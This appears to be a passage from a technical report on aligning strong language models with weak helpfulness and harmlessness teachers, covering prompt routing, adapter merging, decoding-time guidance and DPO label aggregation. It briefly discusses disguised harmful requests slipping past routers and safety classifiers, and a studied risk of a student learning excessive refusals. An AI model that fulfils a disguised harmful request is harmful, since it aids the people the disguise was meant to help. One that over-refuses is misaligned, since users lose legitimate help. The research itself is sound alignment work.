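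*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured how often several classifiers flagged harmful prompts and how often they wrongly flagged benign ones. The table combines those rates with the invented specialists above to show what a router might achieve.

| Classifier used as a router | Harmful prompts flagged | Resulting label accuracy | Benign prompts passed | Resulting label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
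| LlamaGuard | 97.4% | 84.2% | 97.0% | 84.1% |
| Llama prompted as a judge | 85.8% | 80.7% | 95.6% | 83.7% |
| Classifier on a model's activations, tested on unseen datasets | 69.7% | 75.9% | 93.2% | 83.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 36.7% | 66.0% | 99.6% | 84.9% |

All four routers would beat the general teacher on benign prompts. On harmful prompts, LlamaGuard and the prompted judge would beat it comfortably and the activation classifier would beat it by less than a point, but PromptGuard 2, which is designed mainly to catch jailbreaks and injected instructions, would do much worse. PromptGuard 2 also has the lowest rate of false alarms, so choosing a router by that measure would give the worst safety.

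### Why borderline and disguised requests are the hardest

The choice of specialist matters only when the specialists disagree. If one specialist is 85% accurate, the other is 55% accurate, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 46.5% of pairs. If a router is right 80% of the time but all its mistakes fall on those pairs, it is right on only 57% of them. Label accuracy then falls from the expected 79% to 72%, below the general teacher.

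Borderline requests are likely to cause both kinds of trouble. The two specialists disagree about the user locked out of a flat, and the request has no correct domain, since it is risky from a burglar and ordinary from a tenant. A better classifier can't solve this, because the prompt doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two apart.

Disguised requests do have a correct domain, but the person who writes the prompt is trying to hide it. A request for a poison recipe may arrive as a scene from a novel. A router learns from wording, which the attacker controls. Making the router more suspicious can also make it misroute ordinary prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports that a prompted judge caught between 11% and 93% of hidden hostile instructions, depending on how the judge's own prompt was worded. The version that caught 93% also flagged 40.6% of the prompts in OpenOrca, a collection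 of ordinary instructions. At that rate, the helpfulness specialist would see only 59.4% of ordinary prompts, and the labels on them would be right 72.8% of the time.

A designer could therefore measure r separately for obvious and concealed risks. *RAPO* (2026), a method for training models to reason about safety, uses a judge model to grade how complex each prompt's risk is, with explicit requests at the lowest level. A designer could use the same grades to find where a router's accuracy drops below two thirds.

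### Published tests of routing by prompt type

Developers commonly use separate judges for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Llama 2* (2023) used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety because a single model can struggle with both. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simple form of routing, in which each general query belongs to either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset. Neither project used weak teachers as this report defines them.

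In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning. A moderation tool scored its answers to harmful prompts, and a general reward model scored its answers to harmless and ambiguous ones. Routing prompts this way gave a better trade-off between safety and unnecessary refusals than using the general reward model for every prompt. Training on both kinds of prompt also mattered, because a model trained only on harmful prompts gave shorter answers and began to refuse harmless requests. A specialist that scores only harmlessness would not penalize a blank reply to a question about Molotov cocktails, since a blank reply is safe.

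But Kim and colleagues knew each prompt's type from the dataset it came from, so their router was almost perfect. Their ambiguous prompts came from a collection of requests that look toxic but are benign, so they had settled the borderline cases in advance too. The experiment is evidence that specialists help when prompts are assigned correctly, but it provides little evidence about a router that has to infer each prompt's type.

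Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, trained a router to pick which of four small reward models should label each preference pair. The router reads both answers as well as the prompt, which is sensible for safety because a dangerous answer can follow an innocent question. It learned from about 50,000 pairs with human labels. The reward models were generalists with different strengths. The table shows how often the chosen model picked the better answer.

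| Labels from | Familiar type of data | New data, all categories | New data, safety only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model for that column | 81.4% | 87.7% | **97.6%** |
| Majority vote of all four | 83.2% | 85.6% | 96.5% |
| Router | **90.3%** | **87.9%** | 96.2% |

The router was far ahead on familiar data, but its lead almost vanished on new data, and it did worse than both the best single model and the vote on safety pairs. The test also left out pairs that all four models got wrong, so every figure is somewhat too high. A router for weak teachers would face harder conditions, because it would have few human labels to learn from and would have to handle examples its designers had not foreseen.

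Wu and Lu add a second stage, in which the router keeps learning while the student trains. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, the resulting student won 63.2% of comparisons with the model it started from, against 61.6% without the second stage and 61.9% for a student trained with the best single reward model. Wu and Lu did not test the student's safety.

The second stage brings back the circularity, because a low DPO loss counts as evidence that the router chose well. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024) had introduced this signal in *LASeR*, which picks one reward model for each batch of prompts and favours those whose labels lead to a low loss. They argue that a low loss means the labels were informative and consistent, and that a student with some initial training can already tell good answers from bad. But labels can be consistent and still be wrong. If a reward model always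 prefers the longer answer, the student can easily learn that rule, and the loss would probably be low.

In their own tests, with Llama 3 8B as the student, the method beat the best single reward model by an average of 1.45 points across three reasoning datasets. When Wu and Lu re-ran it on AlpacaEval 2, the student scored 60.5%, below the best single model's 61.9%. They observed that this kind of router often settled on one reward model after a few batches. Other researchers have built routers over expert adapters, but those routers learn from strong supervision.

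A designer can also avoid choosing between specialists. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that scores every answer to a safety-related prompt for both helpfulness and safety. An unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little. For the locked-out user, the detailed locksmith answer would score well on both. Both judges have to score each answer, which takes more computation than using one. The designer no longer has to classify the lock request, but does need a rule for combining the two scores.

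## Can separate teachers' signals be merged in the student's weights or during decoding?

The methods described so far combine the teachers' verdicts or scores before the student finishes training, so changing the balance between teachers requires retraining the student. One way to keep the signals separate for longer is to train a LoRA adapter for each teacher and merge the adapters afterwards. Another is to leave the strong model unchanged and use small models to adjust its token probabilities as it generates text.

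In both approaches, a teacher's signal is usually the difference between two weak models, such as a larger and a smaller one, or one model before and after training. The student may already be better than both.

### Learning from the gap between two weak models

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) argues that a student can improve by comparing two answers that are both worse than its own. As long as one answer is better than the other, the difference between them gives the student a direction for improvement, which it can follow beyond the quality of the better answer.

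The simplest test counted the bold headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings on average. After supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs where the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, it wrote 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. With the pairs reversed, DPO cut the average to 1.1.

The same pattern held for general quality, though the gains were much smaller. Geng and colleagues took a public preference dataset and removed the answers of any model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining preferred answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. In a larger experiment, they had a 3B model and a 1.5B model answer the same prompts and always labeled the larger model's answer as preferred,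 without using a judge. An 8B student trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3, an open model with the same starting point. Tülu 3's developers had used far larger models to write the answers and GPT-4o to judge them. The quality gap between the two answers in a pair mattered most, as long as the preferred answers were not much worse than the student's own.

These results are relevant to MACPO, whose loss includes a supervised term that trains the student to imitate a weak teacher's answer. This imitation probably helped Llama 2 70B, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant, but it might hold back a student that has already learned to.

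The jump to 81 headings also suggests a risk in training for harmlessness. If the preferred answers are only slightly more cautious than the rejected ones, the student might learn to refuse far more often than either weak model does. The eight benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and instruction following, so they would not detect this.

### One adapter for each pair of models

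Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, asked whether a student could learn from several such gaps at once. Their method, Preference Delta Aggregation, treats each pair of weak models as one teacher:

1. Two models from the same family, such as Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 1.7B, answer the same questions. The larger model's answer becomes the preferred one.
2. The student trains on those preference pairs with a LoRA adapter. It starts again from its original weights for each pair of models, so every adapter records what one teacher taught.
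3. An algorithm merges the adapters into one, which is then added to the student.

For each of the student's weight matrices, an adapter is a small update of rank at most r, meaning it can change the matrix in at most r independent directions. Merging n adapters by averaging their updates can produce an update of rank up to n times r. If the rank exceeds r, storing the average as a single adapter of the original size discards part of it. Sun and colleagues instead proposed geometric alignment merging (GAM), which always produces an adapter of rank r or less.

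GAM first splits each update into three parts by singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W_i = U_i S_i V_i^{\top}$$

The columns of V_i are the input directions the adapter responds to, the columns of U_i are the directions along which it changes the output, and S_i contains the strengths. The directions and strengths can therefore be averaged separately.

The next step rotates each adapter's directions to match those of a reference adapter, the one that performs best on validation data:

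$$R_i^U=\arg\min_{R\in O(r)}\lVert U_iR-U_1\rVert_F,\qquad R_i^V=\arg\min_{R\in O(r)}\lVert V_iR-V_1\rVert_F$$

Here O(r) is the set of rotations and reflections in r dimensions, and the double bars with the subscript F measure the total distance between two matrices. This step is necessary because the same update can be written in several ways. Suppose two adapters are identical and have rank one, but the decomposition gives u and v for the first and −u and −v for the second. The minus signs cancel within the second adapter, so the updates are equal, yet averaging u with −u gives zero and the merged adapter does nothing. The rotation flips the signs back. To leave each update unchanged, the algorithm rotates the strengths as well:

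$$\tilde U_i=U_iR_i^U,\qquad \tilde S_i=(R_i^U)^{\top}S_iR_i^V,\qquad \tilde V_i=V_iR_i^V$$

Finally, GAM averages each part over the n adapters and multiplies the averages together:

$$\Delta W_{\text{GAM}}=\bar U\,\bar S\,\bar V^{\top}$$

If all the adapters use the same input and output directions, GAM's result equals the ordinary average. Otherwise the two can differ a great deal. In an invented example, two rank-one adapters respond to the same input. One pushes the output in the direction (1, 0) with strength 3, and the other in the direction (0.28, 0.96) with strength 1. The ordinary average is (1.64, 0.48). GAM averages the directions to (0.64, 0.48) and the strengths to 2, which gives (1.28, 0.96). The weaker adapter's direction counts for twice as much as in the ordinary average. The adapters that Sun and colleagues trained for search tasks were similar to this example, with almost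 identical input directions (a mean cosine of 0.99) and very different output directions (0.28).

GAM has no setting for how much each objective should count, which would matter if one adapter came from a helpfulness teacher and another from a harmlessness teacher. It can also change the balance between the objectives, depending on how the adapters' directions overlap. A designer could replace the plain averages with weighted ones. Merging takes about six seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model, so trying many weightings would take little time beyond the evaluation.

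### What merging added to the best single teacher

Sun and colleagues tested two students, Qwen3-8B and Tülu3-8B, on reasoning and search. For reasoning, three pairs of weak models answered 7,473 school mathematics questions, and the tests covered mathematics, science and general knowledge. For search, four pairs answered 8,000 questions by querying a copy of Wikipedia over several steps, and the tests were seven question-answering benchmarks. Every weak model did worse than the students. All the teachers had the same objective of answering correctly, and none of the tests measured harmlessness.

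The table shows average scores. "TIES" is an earlier merging method that drops small changes and resolves conflicts over the sign of a change.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Qwen3-8B, search | Tülu3-8B, reasoning | Tülu3-8B, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 50.7 | 69.3 | 48.7 |
| Best single pair of weak models | 77.2 | 53.7 | 74.5 | 52.3 |
| Two pairs, one after the other | 71.0 | 47.9 | 66.4 | 45.2 |
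| All pairs, data mixed together | 74.9 | 52.8 | 72.7 | 51.7 |
| Merged adapters, ordinary average | 76.5 | 56.9 | 73.7 | 55.7 |
| Merged adapters, TIES | 77.7 | 57.4 | 75.4 | 56.0 |
| Merged adapters, GAM | **79.3** | **58.0** | **77.0** | **56.2** |

With GAM, Qwen3-8B gained 6.8 points on reasoning and 7.3 on search. It beat the student trained on the best single pair by 2.1 and 4.3 points, making this one of the few studies in which several teachers clearly outperformed the best one. Training on all the data at once gave a worse student than training on the best pair alone. Training on two pairs in sequence left the student worse than before training, perhaps because it lost some of its existing abilities.

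The search experiments also matched the amount of training. On the same data, the mixed run took 227 steps and the four separate adapters took 225 in total. Training on the best pair's data four times over took 236 steps and reached only 54.1. But the four adapters together have four times as many trainable parameters as one, and averaging several training runs can help even when they all learned from the same source. Merging four adapters from the best pair, trained with different random seeds, would show how much of the gain depends on having different teachers.

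The benefit of GAM depended on the task. On search, the ordinary average already beat the best pair by 3.2 points, so most of the gain came from merging the adapters at all, not from GAM's particular method. On reasoning, the ordinary average was worse than the best pair, so any gain depended on a better merging method. To isolate the effect of the rotation, Sun and colleagues merged the same four search adapters without it, then scaled the result to the size of the GAM update. On one benchmark, this version scored 37.18 and GAM scored 38.15.

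They also merged every subset of the adapters. Each merge of two beat the better of its two members, even when the other was poor. The Llama pair alone raised the student's search score by only 0.2 points, but adding it to the best pair raised the score from 53.7 to 54.0. Quality still mattered, since the two weakest adapters together scored 52.2, less than the best one alone. In a majority vote, by contrast, weak teachers can outvote a good one. These differences are small and come from single runs. When Sun and colleagues repeated the training with three seeds, GAM's score on one search benchmark varied by 3.3 points.

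Some of the supervision was also less weak than it looks. The best reasoning pair consisted of distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, which had trained on a much larger model's answers. These models did worse than the students on the tests, but they may have passed on some of the larger model's way of reasoning.

### Would merging work for helpfulness and harmlessness?

The nearest evidence comes from merging two search adapters. The student with the Search-R1 adapter adapted its search strategy in 88.9% of cases but checked its information in only 5.3%. With the Qwen3 adapter, the figures were 14.7% and 75.9%. The merged student adapted its search strategy in 56.7% of cases and checked its information in 61.2%. Both figures are above the average of the two specialists but below the better specialist's.

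A search agent benefits from doing both things fairly often, because a question usually needs both. The same loss would be more serious for safety. If merging a harmlessness adapter with a helpfulness adapter weakened it as much, the student would comply with some dangerous requests it had learned to decline.

The labels would also need a new source. Sun and colleagues assumed that the larger model's answer was better, which is reasonable for accuracy but has no clear justification for harmlessness. The larger model's answer to a question about making poison, for example, may be more dangerous because it is more competent. The assumption was noisy even for accuracy. Exactly one answer was correct in only about a fifth of the pairs, and in those the larger model was right 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on search but only about 66% on reasoning. Another pair of search models, from the ZeroSearch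 family, lowered the student's score by 1.3 points on one benchmark. A designer therefore has to test each pair of models before merging it, which takes some trusted labels.

A better source for harmlessness might be one small model before and after safety training, with the preferred answer coming from the trained version and the rejected one from the original. The next method makes the same comparison but uses the models' probabilities directly, without any labels.

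### Using a small model's change as a reward

The score in DPO is the log of how much training has changed the probability of an answer. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (WSPO) takes this score from a small model that has already had preference training, and trains the strong student to change its own probabilities in the same way:

$$\text{loss}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma\log\frac{\pi^{\text{strong}}_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{strong}}_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi^{\text{weak}}_{r}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{weak}}_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

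The first fraction is the change in the student and the second is the change in the weak teacher, for the same answer y, which has |y| tokens. A smaller constant γ means a larger change in the student. Suppose preference training has halved the teacher's probability of some answer. If γ is 1, the student learns to halve its own probability. If γ is 0.5, the student learns to cut its probability to a quarter, and if γ is 0.1, to about a thousandth. The method needs only single answers, because the teacher's change shows whether an answer is good or bad. Zhu and colleagues, who developed the method, found that it worked even with a dataset of rejected answers.

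In Zhu and colleagues' main test, preference training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 2.4% to 4.0%. Transferring that change to a 7-billion-parameter student raised the student's win rate from 39.7% to 49.6%. Training the student directly with DPO on the same preference data left its win rate at 39.3%. They do not explain why the student gained so much more than its teacher.

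They also trained a teacher on HH-RLHF and found that the student, with γ set to 0.1, beat one trained with DPO when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. But the teacher learned from the helpful and harmless conversations together, and the judge gave one overall verdict, so the result doesn't show whether the student became more helpful, more harmless or both. According to the paper's ethics statement, they did not consider safety when designing the loss.

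Each WSPO student learned from only one weak teacher. Extending the method to two specialists looks simple, since their log-changes can be added together. In the lock request from earlier, answer A explains how to pick the lock, B declines and suggests a locksmith, and C gives detailed advice about using one. Suppose the two teachers' training changed the probabilities of these answers as follows:

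| Answer | Helpfulness teacher | Harmlessness teacher | Combined change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pick the lock | ×4 | ×1/8 | ×1/2 |
| B: decline | ×1/4 | ×2 | ×1/2 |
| C: help with a locksmith | ×2 | ×2 | **×4** |

If the teachers voted between A and B, they would split. The combined change raises the probability of C, which both teachers favour, and penalises A and B equally. Doubling the weight on harmlessness squares the third column, so A's probability falls to a sixteenth of its original value while C's rises eightfold. Nobody seems to have trained a student on the sum of two such changes yet, but researchers have combined them during decoding.

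### Steering a strong model while it writes

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, used the same difference without training the large model at all. At each step, the large model proposes probabilities for the next token, and the small models adjust them. With one small specialist per objective, the rule becomes

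$$p(y_t)\;\propto\;\pi^{\text{large}}(y_t)\,\prod_{i}\left(\frac{\pi_i^{\text{small}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\text{small}}(y_t)}\right)^{w_i}$$

Here y_t is a candidate for the next token, and every probability depends on the prompt and the text so far. The specialist π_i is a small model trained on objective i, π_ref is the same model before that training, and w_i is the weight on the objective. If the harmlessness specialist is half as likely as its original version to write a token, the large model's probability for that token also halves, before all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Mitchell and colleagues report that mixing differences this way can adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without further training. A developer could change the weights for each user or each request.

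*MPAW* (multi-preference alignment through weak model collaboration; Chen, Xiong and He, 2025) applies weak-model guidance to conflicting preferences, such as safety and helpfulness. During decoding, it combines guidance from small models with different objectives, including safety classifiers and models that score conciseness. Users can change the weight on each objective without retraining. Chen and colleagues report that MPAW nearly matches multi-objective reinforcement learning, which takes much more compute because it trains the large model itself. It is one of the closest tests of specialist weak teachers, although the evidence comes from a workshop paper.

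Other decoding methods use small reward models in place of the before-and-after difference. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a set-up in which one reward model per objective scores the text as the language model writes it, and the user sets the weight of each objective. *DeAL* (2024) steers larger models with reward models of only 125 million parameters, one trained on the helpful half of HH-RLHF, one on the harmless half and one on both. The third is a generalist of the kind that a pair of specialists should be compared with. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines the predictions of fully fine-tuned models, so its specialists had full-strength supervision.

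Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *PARM* that when specialists are kept separate during decoding, each extra reward model adds computation to every answer, and models trained separately learn nothing about the other objectives. They instead propose one small reward model that takes the weight on each objective as an input. They report that it needs less computation and follows the requested balance more closely than earlier methods. This seems to conflict with the results of Sun and colleagues, whose separate adapters did better than training on mixed data. The mixed run may have done worse because it had to find one compromise for all its data, while PARM's model can behave differently for each set of objective weights.

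### What is lost when the strong model does not train

Mitchell and colleagues compared the effects of model size in pretraining and in fine-tuning. A large pretrained model guided by a small fine-tuned one achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that came from replacing the small model with a large fine-tuned one. Helpfulness depended more on the size of the fine-tuned model. Guiding a large model with a small one therefore keeps much of the large model's knowledge but loses some of the helpfulness that comes from fine-tuning the large model.

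With the decoding rule, the strong model also loses the chance to improve on its teachers by avoiding some of their errors, because those errors go directly into the next-token probabilities.

A small model may also fail to recognise a danger that the large model understands. If harmlessness training has not changed the small model's probabilities for some technical instruction, the ratio in the formula is 1 and the large model writes the instruction as it would without guidance. A trained student might have generalised from simpler cases. The rule also adjusts only one token at a time. Answers A and C to the lock request could both begin with "First", and the guides would have no basis for steering the text away from harm until it mentions a lock pick.

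Finally, the small models have to run alongside the large one whenever it is used. Mitchell and colleagues' method needs one pass through the large model and two through small ones for each token. If a 70-billion-parameter model has two 7-billion-parameter specialists that share one reference model, the three small passes add roughly 30% to the computation. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the full system to check, can recover much of the added time. But the safety training stays in the small models, so anyone who runs the large model alone gets none of it.

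*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* avoids the permanent extra computation by using the difference between weak models to generate better answers and then training the strong model on them. The study did not try two specialists, but with them a designer could test different weightings during decoding, which takes little computation, then train the student on answers generated with the best ones.

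## What should happen when teachers disagree?

Merging adapters or combining small guides during decoding lets a designer postpone deciding how much each teacher should count. The right decision depends on why the teachers disagree. At least one teacher is wrong if they give different answers to the same question, but both may be right if they are answering different questions.

### Errors and conflicts of value

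In the lock request, suppose one weak teacher assigns a probability of 0.9 that answer A (pick the lock) is better than answer B (decline and suggest a locksmith), and another assigns 0.2.

When two teachers disagree about helpfulness, one of them has probably made a mistake. Adding teachers would help, because different mistakes tend to cancel in a vote. But if one teacher judges helpfulness and the other judges harmlessness, more accurate teachers would not settle the disagreement and might widen it. The result of a vote would then depend on how many teachers the designer had assigned to each objective.

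A designer can change that balance by accident. With one teacher for each objective, the average probability for A is 0.55, so A wins narrowly. If the designer adds a second harmlessness teacher to reduce errors, and it also gives A 0.2, the average drops to 0.43 and B wins, even though the new teacher gave the same probability as the first harmlessness teacher. It is safer to combine the teachers within each objective first, and then combine the objectives with deliberately chosen weights.

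The rate of agreement is a rough test of which kind of disagreement a designer faces. Two teachers that judge the same quality, do better than chance and err independently must agree on more than half of all pairs. Agreement below half suggests that they are judging competing qualities. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) measured agreement between pairs of reward models. On dialogue, the two models systematically ranked answers in opposite orders, so improving one objective usually worsened the other. On summarisation, agreement was close to 50%, which suggests that the qualities are largely unrelated. An overall rate can hide a conflict that arises only on risky prompts, so a designer should measure agreement on those prompts separately.

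### One pair under five rules

The log-odds of 0.9 are 2.20 and those of 0.2 are −1.39. The common rules give these results:

| Rule | Calculation | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 | 0.55 |
| Average the log-odds | σ((2.20 − 1.39) / 2) | 0.60 |
| Add the log-odds | σ(2.20 − 1.39) | 0.69 |
| Take one hard label from each teacher | one vote for A, one for B | 0.50 |
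| Put harmlessness first | 0.2 is below one half | B wins |

For two helpfulness teachers, the right rule depends on whether they relied on the same evidence. If they are well calibrated and relied on independent evidence, probability theory supports adding the log-odds, which gives 0.69. If they relied on the same evidence, adding would count it twice, so averaging is better. Teachers that share some of their training data probably fall in between. Hard labels are the worst choice, because they discard how sure each teacher was.

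When one teacher judges helpfulness and the other judges harmlessness, there is no single fact about which answer is better, so none of these numbers is an estimate. Each rule sets a tradeoff between help and safety. A wins when helpfulness has more than 43% of the weight if the designer averages probabilities, or more than 39% if the designer averages log-odds. Equal weights are no more neutral than any others.

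### What DPO learns from pooled labels

Many designers put all the teachers' labels into one dataset and train the student on it with DPO, without choosing a rule for disagreements. This amounts to averaging the teachers' probabilities.

To see why, suppose that a share q of the labels on this pair prefer A, and let d = s(A) − s(B) be the difference between the student's DPO scores. A label for A has the loss −log σ(d), and a label for B has the loss −log σ(−d), which equals −log(1 − σ(d)). The average loss on the pair is

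$$L(d)=-q\log\sigma(d)-(1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

and its slope is

$$\frac{dL}{dd}=\sigma(d)-q$$

The slope is zero only where σ(d) = q, and the loss rises on either side of that point. A student that can set d freely for each pair therefore learns to prefer A with probability q. If each teacher supplies half of the labels and picks A as often as its probability implies, then

$$q=\tfrac12(0.9)+\tfrac12(0.2)=0.55$$

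Before training, d is zero, so the slope is 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05. With the helpfulness teacher alone, it would be −0.4, eight times as steep. If each teacher instead always labels the answer it rates higher as preferred, q is 0.5 and the initial slope is zero, so the student learns only to stay undecided on this pair.

The shares also depend on how much data each teacher labels. If the two teachers labelled this pair in the same ratio as the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF (about 118,000 to 44,000), q would be 0.71.

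The same loss appears in work on noisy labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) describes conservative DPO, which Cui and colleagues used, as a weighted sum of ordinary DPO losses. If 45% of labels are assumed to be reversed, this sum is exactly the loss above. The student therefore trains the same way whether 45% of the labels are mistakes or a harmlessness teacher is right to disagree.

When teachers disagree because some labels are wrong, a designer can sometimes correct for the errors. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives weights that restore the result of training on clean labels if the rates of reversal are known. For example, if 20% of labels are reversed at random and 55% of the observed labels favour A, the true share favouring A is (0.55 − 0.2) / 0.6, or about 58%. This correction does not apply when teachers disagree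 because helpfulness conflicts with safety, since there is no true share to recover.

### Adding reward scores

Suppose the teachers are reward models and the designer adds their scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A leads by 2.20 on helpfulness and trails by 1.39 on harmlessness, so it leads by 0.81 overall, which corresponds to the 0.69 in the table. With β = 0.5, a student trained towards that total multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by about 5, compared with about 1.5 for a student trained on the pooled labels.

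The difference matters much more when an answer is very dangerous. Suppose the harmlessness teacher is almost certain that A is worse and gives it a probability of 0.001. The average probability is still 0.45, because the average of two probabilities can't fall below half of the larger one. If the student started with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of A, training on pooled labels would leave them at nearly 7 to 1. Adding the scores instead would cut the odds by a factor of about 12,000. With two helpfulness teachers, each at 0.9, the average would be 0.60 and A would win, while the sum of the scores would still favour B.

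Adding the teachers' scores can let an overconfident teacher dominate the total. A helpfulness teacher that gives 0.9999 where it should give 0.9 would outweigh a justified low score from the harmlessness teacher. The scores have to be calibrated against each other before anyone adds them.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved a general version of the result for pooled labels. When the data doesn't show which objective each judge used, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. Borda count tends to give extreme scores less weight than averaging the scores would. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that DPO and a reward model trained on the pooled labels lead to the same policy, so switching from one to the other would not solve the problem.

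Borda count also depends on which answers are in the dataset. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups of users and three possible answers. One group scores the answers 6, 1 and 4, and the other scores them 3, 9 and 4, so the second answer has the highest average. When the third answer makes up 2% of the alternatives in the data, DPO also favours the second. When it makes up 4%, DPO favours the first, even with unlimited data. If the two groups were specialist teachers, sampling a few more answers that neither ranks highest could shift the balance between helpfulness and safety.

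This also limits the derivation above, which holds exactly when each prompt has a single pair. With three or more answers, one score per answer may be unable to match all the averaged probabilities at once. A real student also shares weights across prompts, so it can't fit each pair independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example in which DPO improved the average reward when each pair appeared equally often, but lowered it below the untrained model's when one pair appeared ten times as often as the others.

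Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF to test what pooling does. They trained one reward model on the helpful half, one on the harmless half and one on both. They then gave each model pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The labels came from people, so this was not a test of weak teachers.

| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
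|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both halves, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Pooling kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness, but the model still preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time. In the last row, the model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer and ranks answers by the bottom of that range. The range is wide where the two objectives conflict, so this method penalises disputed answers without needing a record of which objective produced each label. It roughly halved the error on jailbreaks but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points. The study measured only the reward models' rankings and did not train an assistant on them.

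A designer with separate weak teachers has less need for this method, because they can record which teacher gave each label. Shirali and colleagues proved that without information about who gave each label, no method can reliably learn which answer has the best average score. When that information is available, they suggest fitting one reward model per group, averaging the scores, relabeling the pairs and then running DPO. They warn that this takes extra training and storage, but most of that work is already done if the designer has specialist weak teachers that score answers.

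### Dropping disputed pairs

The simplest way to handle disagreement is to train only on pairs that all the teachers judge the same way. This is a reasonable way to reduce errors on individual questions, since unanimous labels are more often right. But it shrinks the dataset and doesn't remove mistakes that the teachers share.

Dropping disputed labels can also be justified when the teachers judge different things. Suppose each teacher labels the lock pair at random according to its probability. Both pick A 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2) and both pick B 8% of the time (0.1 × 0.8). Among the unanimous labels, A wins 18/26, or 69%, the same result as adding the scores. Shirali and colleagues proved that DPO on unanimous labels, with a suitable adjustment, finds the policy that is best for the average score. They also proved that, with more than three groups of judges, every direct loss with this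 property has to discard the disputed labels.

In their experiment, they trained Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF prompts, with labels from three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. The DPO-trained student agreed with the average score on 71.7% of test pairs when it learned from unanimous labels, against 67.4% when each label came from one randomly chosen group. They got the unanimous labels by sampling the groups repeatedly until all three agreed. This avoids losing any pairs but works only if the judges sometimes label the same pair differently. In the lock example, a single round would lose 74% of the label pairs.

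The argument also fails if each teacher always picks the answer it prefers. The lock pair would then always split the vote and never enter the dataset, and neither would any similar pair in which the more useful answer is the more dangerous one. Answer C, for example, gives detailed advice about using a locksmith. Both teachers prefer C to B, so the student would learn to be more helpful than a bare refusal. But the helpfulness teacher slightly prefers A to C, so that pair would be excluded too. The remaining data would not teach the student whether to explain lock-picking.

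Keeping only the pairs on which all objectives agree can discard most of the data. For a comparison, *STAGE* (2026) sampled 16 answers to each of 20,000 prompts and kept only the pairs in which the preferred answer was at least as good on all 15 measures. After this filter and the paper's sampling limits, fewer than 2,000 training examples remained. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025), a study of image generation, discarded 82% of its data this way and got worse results than with a method that kept the conflicting pairs and told the model which objective each label served. When trained only on conflicting pairs, ordinary DPO did 11.5% worse than on a random sample, while the paper's method did 5.1% worse. Conflicting pairs therefore contain useful information, but they are hard to use if the model isn't told which objective each label serves.

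*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) compared two ways of choosing pairs to label, using language models and a fixed budget. One could choose any pairs, and the other could choose only pairs that did not conflict. Keeping informative conflicts gave better results, although the labels came from reward models rather than people.

Designers who filter out disagreements should at least discard pairs rather than whole answers. *GPDPO* (2026) recovers training data from answers that a conflict filter discarded. It finds pairs in which one answer is at least as good as the other on every objective and better on at least one. For example, the teachers disagree about whether answer A is better than B, but A is clearly better than a lock-picking explanation that is equally risky and also wrong.

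### Weighting by confidence

Confidence weights reduce the influence of less certain labels instead of dropping them. Under the CW-PO formula, the helpfulness teacher's label for A has a weight of 0.8 (0.9 − 0.1) and the harmlessness teacher's label for B has a weight of 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2). By the derivation above, the student's probability of preferring A would settle at 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57. If the designer averaged the two teachers' probabilities first, the pair would get one label for A with a weight of 0.1 and would have little effect on training.

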